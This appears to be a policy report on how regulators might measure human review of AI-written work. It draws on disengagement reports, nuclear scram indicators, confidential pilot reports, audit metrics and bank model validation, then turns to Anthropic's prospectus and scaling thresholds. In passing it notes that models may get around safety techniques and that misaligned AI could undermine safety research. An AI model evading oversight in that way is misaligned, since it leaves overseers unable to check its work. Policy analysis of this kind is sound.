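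The records don't establish how good the reviews were. A review that took two days may have included ten minutes of reading and a long wait in a queue. More comments could mean worse code or more careful reviewers. Scrutiny per line could also fall while comments rise, if the changes grow faster than the comments. In DX's records, the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines in a year, or 64%. If comments per review rose by 20% over the same period, comments per line would fall by about 27%.

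Data from public code repositories are very different from Jellyfish's. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests by AI agents that were merged in May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub, the site that hosts them. The sample is small, with a margin of error of more than six percentage points, and a developer could have read the code without leaving a review. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that review of pull requests by one agent, OpenAI's Codex, took a tenth as long as review of people's, and questioned how thorough it was. Part of the difference from Jellyfish's data probably comes from the samples, because companies that pay Jellyfish to track their engineers are likely to have formal review procedures, whereas public repositories include many tiny projects.

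An agency using such records would have to correct for this selection by matching the firms they came from to its register of businesses and weighting the results. It would therefore need to know which firms those were, and Chen and Stratton's data are anonymised. Every supplier would also have to record, using the same definitions, whether a person or an AI wrote each change and which of the two reviewed it. The agency would also need a contract or legal power to secure the supply, because, as Goldschlag warns, a private company can stop producing statistics whenever they become unprofitable.

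Even then, the records would cover only software. A cheaper first step would be to ask a few hundred surveyed firms to let the agency compare their answers with their logs. If firms that said they reviewed everything had opened 60% of the changes, the agency would know roughly how much to discount that answer.

### Two questions that agencies could add

The first question would measure delegation:

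> In the last two weeks, did AI complete any whole task for this business, such as fixing a program, answering a customer or deciding a claim? Include AI built into other software. If yes, think of the kind of task that AI completed most often. About how many did it complete? (Fewer than 10; 10 to 99; 100 to 999; 1,000 or more; don't know)

The question would miss AI that the respondent hasn't noticed, even with the reminder about other software. It would also miss work that AI nearly finishes, so a firm whose AI did 90% of every task might report none. Asking only about the most common task keeps the question answerable but can leave out the most important one. For example, a lender whose chatbot answered 5,000 customers and whose AI decided 50 loans would report only on the chatbot.

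The second would measure review of the same tasks:

> For how many of those tasks did a person examine the result closely enough to find and correct a mistake before the business used it? Do not count checks by AI. (All; more than half; half or fewer; none; don't know)

This wording excludes approvals by AI and should discourage respondents from counting a click as a review. But a manager may wrongly believe that staff read everything, and the answer wouldn't show how many mistakes staff missed. The question also leaves out checks made after the business has used the result, such as a weekly audit of chatbot conversations.

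Firms would have less reason to exaggerate to a statistical agency than to a regulator, because US law lets the Census Bureau use their answers only to produce statistics. When the agency asks how much of the work delegated to AI is reviewed by people, it should publish the share of firms that answer "don't know" instead of dropping those answers. A firm that delegates thousands of tasks to AI and can't say whether anyone checks them may need attention as much as one that says nobody does.

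## What has safety reporting taught about counting human intervention?

Transport and nuclear regulators have long collected figures comparable to statistics on how much AI work people review. California counted how often people took over from self-driving cars until it abolished the count in April 2026. The US nuclear regulator counts unplanned reactor shutdowns, and American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in return for some protection from penalties. These two schemes have each lasted more than 25 years.

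### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report every year how often the cars "disengaged". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a case where the car detected a failure in its self-driving technology and switched it off, or where the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. In a car with no driver, it was a case where someone had to deactivate the technology for safety.

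Companies also reported their test mileage, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned against using that figure as a safety score. According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

One reason is that some roads are much harder than others. Consider two invented companies that each drive 100,000 miles:

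| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Motorway disengagements | 9 | 1 |
| City miles | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| City disengagements | 20 | 80 |
| Miles per disengagement, all roads | 3,448 | 1,235 |

Company B's cars go twice as far between disengagements as Company A's, both on motorways (20,000 miles against 10,000) and in cities (1,000 against 500). Company A's overall figure is nearly three times as good only because Company B does most of its testing where driving is difficult.

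The count also depended on the test drivers' judgement. A cautious driver took over before the car got into trouble, and each early takeover made the company's figure worse. A company could have improved its figure by telling drivers to wait longer, which would have made the tests more dangerous.

The disengagement reports covered less of the important driving as the technology matured, because cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a full commercial service, were exempt. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, the only company running a full commercial service, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, and did not have to report disengagements for miles driven under its deployment permit.

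When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The Assembly's paper notes that the DMV knew of such stoppages only from social media and news reports.

The rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 replace disengagements with more specific events:

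| What companies report | What counts | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away | Testing and deployed |
| Hard braking | A car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| System failures | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction | Testing and deployed |
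| Miles driven | All miles | Testing and deployed |
| Crashes | The same details that the federal government requires | Testing and deployed |

For each immobilisation, the company must also report how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These measures depend less on a driver's judgement, since sensors can record hard braking automatically. They are still not counts of mistakes, because a car that brakes hard when a child runs into the road has acted correctly.

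Statistics on AI review could easily have the same problems as disengagement counts. An overall intervention rate would favour a company that gives its agents easy tasks, which supports IFP's request for separate figures for each type of task. If a low rate makes a company look good, its managers also have a reason to discourage people from intervening. And a rule that covers only experimental AI systems would stop applying to them once they enter ordinary use, when they do most of their work.

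The comparison with test drivers is limited because a test driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time, so somebody supervised even the miles without a disengagement. When nobody intervenes in an AI agent's work, it may be because nobody looked at it.

### Remote help for robotaxis

When a robotaxi's software can't determine how to proceed, a remote worker can help, typically by answering a question or suggesting what to do, without steering the car. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often this happens. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

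Waymo did disclose that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If all the cars were on the road at once, the assistants could give each car an average of at most 84 seconds of attention an hour. The actual time could be far lower, but this upper limit doesn't depend on how the company defines help. An AI developer's number of reviewers and volume of work would set a similar limit on the average time its staff could spend on each output.

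Even if companies disclosed how often remote workers help their cars, the number would be hard to interpret. A car requests help when it can't proceed or is unsure, so the number partly measures how often the car detects that it has a problem, and it excludes cases where the car is confidently wrong. Similarly, if AI agents stop to consult a person less often, they could have become more capable or merely more confident.

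Human help does not always improve the outcome. Markey's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Counting this as a successful human intervention would be misleading, so a report on AI review should record whether reviewers' changes were right.

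Companies also distinguish between advising a car and driving it. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff had never moved a robotaxi in its US road operations, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. California's new rules define both roles and set qualifications for them, but they do not require companies to report how often remote assistants give advice. If an assistant's advice gets a stuck car moving again, the stop doesn't count as an immobilisation, so the company need not report it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced a bill that would require reporting on remote assistance.

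### Reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more developed system. Each indicator has fixed thresholds, and crossing a threshold leads to a set response. The NRC introduced it in 2000 because critics found its earlier assessments of nuclear plants subjective and inconsistent. Plant operators calculate their indicators every quarter and send them to the NRC.

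One indicator counts unplanned "scrams", which are rapid shutdowns of a reactor, whether automatic or by an operator. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula, which uses the previous four quarters:

indicator = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ hours of operation

"Operation" here means that the reactor is critical, meaning it is sustaining a chain reaction. A reactor running at 80% of capacity over a year would operate for about 7,000 hours, so the result is roughly the number of scrams in a typical year. Dividing by hours stops a reactor from looking safe just because it was switched off for months.

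The result falls into one of four colour bands. A manual from the NRC (2026) describes what follows if the other indicators and inspection results are all green:

| Band | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3.0 | Routine inspections only |
| White | Above 3.0 | The operator analyses the causes, and the NRC inspects that analysis |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | The operator also examines whether its safety culture contributed; the NRC assesses for itself how far the problem extends |
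| Red | Above 25.0 | An outsider assesses the safety culture, the operator meets the NRC's commissioners and makes written commitments, and the NRC considers further action, including a shutdown order |

The Callaway reactor in Missouri crossed the first threshold after three unplanned scrams in 2020, the engineering news site GlobalSpec reported. Three scrams in 7,000 hours would have given a score of exactly 3.0, which is still green, but Callaway had run for fewer hours than normal. At 6,000 hours, for example, its score would have been 3.5. The NRC moved the plant into the second of its five oversight categories, which meant additional inspections.

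A plant can't leave a higher category just by waiting for its score to improve. If an indicator returns to green before the NRC has finished the extra inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the original colour and keeps it open until the operator satisfies the inspectors. This keeps a bad quarter in the calculation until someone has found out what went wrong.

The NRC set the boundary between green and white so that about 95% of plants' past results would be green. It set the higher boundaries by using computer models of plants to estimate how many scrams would raise the yearly risk of damage to the reactor core by 1 in 100,000 (yellow) or 1 in 10,000 (red).

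Chance alone will put some plants over the lower threshold, so an inspection is a better first response than a fine. If 100 reactors each run for 7,000 hours a year and average one scram, about two of them will have four or more in a typical year and be rated white, even though they are no worse than the others.

### Did the nuclear indicators give warning?

Before introducing the indicators, the NRC tested them on past data from 17 reactors it had already rated. The indicators generally separated the poor plants from the superior ones but were less effective for plants in between. Some of the poor plants had design problems that no indicator measured. The NRC acknowledges that some serious events may come with little or no warning.

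Davis-Besse, in Ohio, was one of the plants the NRC had rated as average for this test. In March 2002, two years after the system began, workers there unexpectedly found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. Counting shutdowns can't reveal corrosion that hasn't yet caused a shutdown. A task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC had failed to use available information, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

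The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined the system's first five full years in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). It found that 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports, or about 0.5%, were outside the green band. Inspectors recorded 98 findings above green in the same period. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one problem can keep an indicator above green for several quarters. The GAO concluded that the whole system, including inspections, was not as good as it could be at spotting early signs of decline. Inspectors told the GAO that decline often came from complacent management, human performance problems or a failure to correct known faults, which a count of scrams measures only indirectly.

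When indicators and inspections first pointed to decline at a plant run by the Arizona Public Service Company, the owner blamed isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group. That explanation is sometimes correct, as the example of the 100 reactors shows. But the indicators were useful here because the white result had triggered extra inspections, which found more problems like those the owner had called isolated. The plant's rating fell further, and the owner eventually replaced its senior managers.

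US reactors seem to have become safer since 2000. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the average yearly number of indicators outside green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Operators could have achieved some of that drop by managing their scores. But much of the improvement is probably real, because the yearly number of "precursor" events, which the NRC identifies using fairly constant risk criteria, also fell by about 60%.

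The NRC is now using these trends to justify less oversight. In March 2026 it voted for a smaller programme that, with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Its staff had also proposed ending the separate inspection that verifies the indicators and moving its important parts into other inspections, because the checks had rarely found errors that would change a plant's category. That is a reasonable way to save inspectors' time, but operators may have reported accurately partly because they expected someone to check.

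The industry wants to go further. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argues for abolishing a second indicator, which counts only scrams with complications. Every such event already appears in the main scram count and leads to an inspection, so the extra indicator gives no early warning. It also causes arguments. Four of the eight requests since 2022 to clarify the indicators were about its definition. The trade association has an obvious interest in less oversight, but a measure that mostly repeats what inspectors already know is a poor use of their time.

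### What AI regulators could take from the nuclear system

The most useful features are the fixed formula, the response agreed in advance, and the rule that a better score doesn't cancel an inspection. Under a similar rule, a company whose review coverage fell sharply for one quarter and then recovered would still have to explain the fall.

The thresholds themselves would be much harder to copy. The NRC could judge what was normal from about 100 reactors, and it had engineering models that linked scrams to the risk of an accident. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and nobody has a comparable model of how much harm follows when review coverage falls from 60% to 40%.

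Reactor shutdowns are also much easier to identify than careless reviews. The NRC calls its data on scrams, or rapid shutdowns, objective and generally not open to interpretation. A careless review leaves no trace, so a regulator could set precise colour bands for review coverage and still be counting clicks rather than careful reviews.

Even with scrams, industry representatives said that counting manual shutdowns could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC tried a replacement indicator for six months but kept the original, partly because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams. If regulators counted every halted AI agent against its developer, staff might likewise have a reason to let a doubtful run continue.

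The NRC also distinguishes measures of serious events from measures that may worsen beforehand, such as unplanned changes in a reactor's power. The chemical industry makes a similar distinction between lagging and leading indicators. For AI, errors that reach customers are a late sign of poor review. Less review time per change might be an earlier sign, though it could also mean that the changes had become simpler.

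Apollo Research proposes that AI companies test their reviewers with planted flaws, and the NRC's rules for emergency drills may be the best model for this. To keep a green rating, a plant's staff must get at least 90% of the key emergency decisions right in drills and real events. The NRC realised that a plant could meet this standard by coaching the same small team every year, so it added a second indicator requiring at least 80% of key emergency staff to take part. An AI company could likewise send all the planted flaws to its best reviewers, so it should report how many of its reviewers it tested as well as how many flaws they caught.

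### Confidential reports from pilots

Scrams are obvious to everyone at the plant, but a pilot who misreads an instruction and corrects the mistake in time may be the only person who knows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to hear about such incidents, but pilots had little reason to report them to the agency that could suspend their licences. The pilots' union told the FAA that "you cannot be the recipient of the information", according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA therefore pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA, which cannot punish pilots, runs it.

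Anyone involved in aviation can send in a report, including air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA protects them:

1. The reporter fills in a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report to the authorities with the names included.
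3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. NASA removes anything else that could identify the people involved, then analyses the report and shares safety lessons with the FAA and the public.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It may still learn of a violation in another way, such as from radar records. It can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was accidental, the pilot has a receipt showing that they reported the incident to NASA within 10 days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. This waiver, which doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence, gives pilots a reason to report their accidental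 violations.

The number of reports doesn't measure how often incidents happen, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. Suppose 500 incidents happen in one year and people report 10% of them, or 50. The next year 400 incidents happen, but after a publicity campaign people report 20% of them, or 80. Reports have risen by 60% even though incidents have fallen by 20%. Several people may also report the same event, and pilots who fear a penalty have more reason to report than those who don't. In a briefing, NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to detect safety issues, including weak signals, and to generate hypotheses, not as a "Big Data" system or a tool for enforcement.

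A similar scheme could uncover problems that AI companies' logs can't, because reviewers know whether they read a change before approving it. If 30 reviewers at different companies told a neutral body that they had stopped reading test code because agents produced too much of it, regulators would learn about a problem that coverage figures didn't show. They would need a survey or an audit to find out how common it was.

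The protection for people who report is the hardest part to copy. The FAA can offer pilots valuable protection because it controls the penalty they fear. Software engineers don't need a government licence to review code, and are more likely to worry about losing their jobs or missing promotions. A regulator could promise not to fine a company over an employee's report, but only the company or a new law could protect the employee from the company. Removing names would also hide less than it does in aviation, because so few developers work at the frontier that a description of an unusual failure might identify the team.

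Confidential reports would also miss the errors that reviewers don't notice. Pilots who fly at the wrong altitude usually find out from an instrument or a controller, but a reviewer who reads a change carefully and still misunderstands it may never find out.

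## What has financial reporting taught about disclosing review?

Accounting firms have a problem much like AI developers' problem. Junior staff do most of the work on an audit, senior staff review it, and the investors who rely on the result can't see how closely anyone looked. In November 2024 the US audit regulator adopted a rule that would have made firms publish statistics on this, but withdrew it less than three months later. Older rules on companies' internal controls and banks' models have lasted. They rely less on counting reviews and more on independent tests of whether the checks work.

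### Counting senior auditors' hours

The regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private body whose rules take effect only if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them. Its rule covered every firm that was the lead auditor of at least one larger listed company. According to the PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Performance Metrics*, each firm would have filed firm-wide figures once a year on one form and figures for individual audits on another.

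Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Requirements Related to Metric Disclosures and Audit Firm Reporting* (2024) quotes the board as wanting insight into "how engagements are staffed", including senior involvement and workload. TXCPA's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm and Engagement-Level Metrics Disclosures* (2025) gives examples of what firms would have reported. The last column suggests a counterpart for AI work:

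| Area | What an audit firm would report | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Partner and manager involvement | Senior auditors' hours compared with junior staff's | Reviewers' hours compared with the volume of AI work |
| Workload | Average weekly hours, by quarter | AI outputs waiting for each reviewer |
| Training | Average training hours a year | Reviewers' training on the systems they check |

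The other five areas were general experience, experience in the client's industry, staff retention, the timing of audit hours and the firm's history of restatements (corrections to accounts it had already approved), which was the only area that measured a result.

The senior staff's share of audit hours would be a poor measure of supervision once AI does the junior work. Suppose senior staff spend 600 hours on an audit and juniors spend 2,400, so the senior share is 20%. If AI takes over half of the juniors' work, the senior share rises to 33% (600 ÷ 1,800). The audit now looks more closely supervised, although the senior staff worked the same number of hours and also had the AI's output to check. AI developers would have the same problem if they compared reviewers' hours only with other people's hours.

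### Why the rule failed

The board's main argument was that voluntary reporting hadn't worked. Large audit firms already published some figures, but PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) describes them as inconsistent between firms and from year to year, with no common definitions. The figures also generally left out individual audits, which investors said they most wanted to know about, and firms could stop publishing them at any time. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 have much the same problems.

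The audit industry's Center for Audit Quality told the SEC in a letter that approving the rule was not in the public interest and that the board had not done enough economic analysis (CAQ, 2025). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants warned that the rule could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing listed companies, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025). This worry is fair because a firm with three listed clients would need much the same record-keeping as one with three thousand. It applies less to frontier AI, where the reporting proposals cover a few very large companies that already log most of the data.

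Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Adopts Auditor Performance Metrics, Increased Firm Reporting Rules* reports that the board cut its list from 11 metrics to eight areas after hearing comments.

The rule had also taken more than nine years to reach adoption. PCAOB's *Docket 041* dates the first discussion paper to July 2015 and the formal proposal to April 2024. The board adopted the rule on 21 November 2024, just after a presidential election, and sent it to the SEC the next day. In January the SEC gave itself until 11 March 2025 to decide. SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) records that the board withdrew the rule on 11 February, so the commission never voted on it.

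Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* said a revised version of the rules was unlikely to appear within four years. Their history suggests that investors may not get data even when the same group keeps asking for it. The costs fell on a few well-organised firms, while the benefits were spread thinly over millions of shareholders. A duty to report AI review would have the same political weakness, and its supporters might do better to settle the definitions early than to spend nine years on them.

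### Do staffing figures predict bad audits?

In 2022 the UK's Financial Reporting Council set out a narrower plan to collect common indicators from the largest audit firms, covering each firm as a whole. The indicators included quality inspection results and staffing measures such as partners' involvement. Figures for a whole firm can hide an audit that the partner barely looked at, which the American rule would have exposed. But readers could compare the staffing figures with what inspectors found. A company that published its review coverage could likewise publish the results of tests with planted flaws.

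There is little evidence that outsiders can identify a bad audit from statistics. *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) compared 15 measures that researchers commonly use with the confidential findings of PCAOB inspectors and of audit firms' own inspections. Only three predicted both sets of findings: restatements, whether the client's profit was just above zero, and the audit fee. The fee is a rough proxy for effort, so the result gives some support to counting hours. The study didn't test the PCAOB's staffing metrics, because American firms don't publish them.

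Even a good indicator would raise many false alarms, because audit failures are rare. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 audits, 10 are seriously defective. A staffing measure flags 100 of the audits as thinly supervised, including 4 of the defective ones. A flagged audit is four times as likely to be defective as the average audit, but 96 of the 100 flagged audits are fine. Low review coverage would probably work the same way, giving a reason to examine a company's AI work but only weak grounds for accusing the company of anything.

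### Certifying that the checks work

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires no count of reviews. It makes named people vouch for a company's internal controls, meaning the procedures that stop errors from reaching its accounts:

1. Every quarter, the chief executive and the finance chief certify the accounts and state what they concluded about the controls behind the company's disclosures.
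2. Every year, management assesses the controls over financial reporting and states whether they are effective.
3. At larger companies, the outside auditor tests those controls and gives its own opinion.
4. If anyone finds a "material weakness", the company must disclose it and cannot call its controls effective.

A material weakness is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, in a company's financial controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material error in its accounts in time. A company can have a material weakness even if no error has happened. A similar rule for AI work would make a developer disclose that its reviewers could easily miss a serious flaw in training code, even if nobody had yet found one. This risk can't be measured by counting defects, because the count includes only flaws that people have already found.

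Companies often disclose weak controls late. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed a weakness while the accounts were wrong, and that share fell over the years. The rest had told investors that their controls worked. Managers and auditors were therefore missing or playing down weaknesses serious enough to require corrections to the accounts.

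Incentives may partly explain why some companies hide weaknesses in their financial controls. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu found no sign that companies suffered more for hiding a weakness. After a restatement, lawsuits and management departures were more common at companies that had disclosed a weakness. Disclosure shows that managers knew about the problem, which helps plaintiffs. A developer that disclosed that people review little of its AI's work would run the same risk.

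The auditor's test is expensive but seems to be worth something. The GAO reported in 2025 that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when they lost their exemption from the test. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings by leaving undisclosed weaknesses unfixed. The earnings estimate depends on how well the comparison companies match, so I would not rely on the exact ratio. The estimates do suggest that a management statement is worth much less without an outside test.

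The Act already covers a small part of AI-written code. Auditors who test a company's controls usually check how it changes the software behind its accounts, and ask for evidence that somebody authorised and tested each change in a sample. The company therefore needs that evidence if an agent rewrites the program that calculates revenue, but the Act doesn't cover an agent's changes to the program that trains the next model, because a mistake there doesn't make the accounts wrong.

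### Independent validation at banks

Banks use statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. Under guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2011, banks should keep an inventory of these models and have each one validated, generally by people who neither built nor use it. Validators examine whether the model's design makes sense, monitor whether it still works as intended, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers but 320 defaulted, the validators would look for the reason.

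The guidance calls the aim "effective challenge" and says it depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. This is a stricter standard for review than most of the proposals for AI work set. Claude Code's team lets the author of a change be its only human reviewer. A bank that let a model's developer be its only validator would not meet the condition on incentives, however competent the developer was. A reviewer who spots a problem but can't delay a release would lack influence, and figures for review coverage or reviewer time would not show this.

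When regulators revised the guidance in 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving," according to Bodkin and colleagues, who quote the revision. The guidance covers a bank's ordinary credit-scoring formula but not an agent that answers customers or drafts loan decisions. Banks still have a general duty to manage the risks of using such agents, but the most detailed official account of how to check a model doesn't cover the models that are hardest to check.

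There is a reasonable case for waiting, because comparing predictions with outcomes works badly when an agent writes a different program every hour instead of making thousands of similar forecasts. But the regulators could have kept the principle that somebody independent should be able to challenge the work, since it doesn't depend on the type of model.

### What bank supervisors see in confidence

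US bank supervision uses both public and confidential information. Every quarter, banks file standard public reports on their assets, loans and income. The largest banks also give the Federal Reserve much more detailed confidential data for its stress tests, including data on individual loans. Examiners also visit each bank and grade it from 1 to 5 on six subjects, including the quality of its management. The bank learns its grades but may not publish them.

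The banks' figures are useful in large part because banks must follow standard instructions, including on what counts as an overdue loan. AI developers can still decide for themselves what counts as a review.

Secrecy can do harm when supervisors know about a problem and don't act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review of the collapse. Depositors and most investors did not know about these findings. The review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Cotra's worry that a confidential AI agency might respond too slowly therefore has a precedent, and bank supervisors had far more staff and experience than any AI agency is likely to start with.

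### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026 before the company listed in November, treats AI-written work as a business risk. It states that Claude models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do the company's research, including its safety research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. It adds that some models have become better at getting around safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline.

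These passages describe the oversight gap quite well, but without numbers. The number that made headlines was about delegation. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. The passages that Nolan quotes do not include the share of this work that a person reads. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing in early November added new text on AI safety.

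Investors have good reason to want the missing figure for how much AI work people review. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", or having AI improve its successors, as the company's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals otherwise. If the plan depends on AI doing the research, it also depends on catching the AI's mistakes.

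### When would review become material?

Under US securities law, a company may usually stay silent about a fact, even a material one, unless a specific rule requires disclosure or silence would make another statement misleading. A fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may or may not happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large it would be.

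Three duties are the most likely to cover human review:

- A company must describe the material risks of investing in it.
- Its quarterly and annual reports must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its business.
- Whatever it does say must not be a half-truth.

The last duty has the most force. Suppose a listed developer tells investors that its engineers review the code its agents write, but they open only 5% of the changes. The developer had no duty to mention review, but investors could argue that it had misled them. Warnings can also mislead. Federal appeals judges in California have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing a risk as something that might happen when it allegedly already had. A developer that warns that agents "could" undermine its research would risk a similar lawsuit if it already knew that they had done so on a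 serious scale.

Companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. A serious break-in caused by an unreviewed AI agent could therefore trigger a report, but only after the harm was done. No special rule requires companies to report a fall in human review within days.

Large dangers can still fall below the materiality threshold. If a developer's review coverage dropped from 60% to 20%, the yearly chance of a failure that would cost the company $10 billion might rise from 1% to 3%. The expected yearly loss would then rise by $200 million, about 1.2% of the $17.0 billion in revenue that Rijo reports for Anthropic's third quarter. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that is material. If the same failure also did $100 billion of damage to people who could never recover it from the company, the calculation would not include that harm.

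Chakravorti (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, arguing that AI companies should produce a second prospectus on the risks to people other than investors. Securities filings exist to help people price shares, and making them cover public safety too would probably serve neither purpose well.

A stock market listing may still make a company's voluntary figures more reliable. When Anthropic published its automation index in September, it urged other developers to share similar metrics regularly using a public method (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Now that its shares trade publicly, investors who lose money could sue over a materially false figure, even one published only in a blog post, if the company knew it was false or was reckless in not knowing. Its lawyers may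 respond by checking the figures more carefully or by advising the company to publish fewer.

The internal control rules will take longer to apply. Newly listed companies normally don't need management's yearly assessment or the auditor's opinion until their second annual report, probably early 2028 for Anthropic. Shareholders can't do much to speed up disclosure either. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, enough to defeat any resolution asking for review statistics.

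Anthropic could also disclose review through the reports it owes shareholders as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose, which for Anthropic is developing AI responsibly, and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires it to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted those interests, using standards that the board chooses. If the board chose review coverage as one of those standards, the report would have to include facts about how well the company had met it.

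## What level should trigger concern, and what should follow?

Bodkin and colleagues pointed out in October 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said what level of its published figures would lead it to limit its own work. That still appears to be true in early December. If Claude led 60% of Anthropic's research next year, or if people read 20 flagged transcripts a week instead of 50, Anthropic would not have broken any promise. Anthropic wrote in September that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down, but it did not say which numbers should lead to a slowdown.

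Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework could set limits on the September figures or on something else.

### The thresholds in companies' safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks last revised in July 2026, already includes a trigger for research automation. Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

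This threshold is closer to what people fear than a count of code changes is, but it is much harder to observe. In August, Anthropic told the public that it had not yet reached a factor of two. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. On 10 November the company said in another filing that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier Anthropic had published a system card in which it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model, while the filing also considered where the research was heading.

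The policy would be easier to apply if it stated how sure Anthropic has to be that the threshold has been reached. The threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's range of roughly 1.3 to 3. According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately considered a doubling plausible in August, so it would have had to act by then if plausibility were enough, but it might still not have to act if the whole range had to be above 2.

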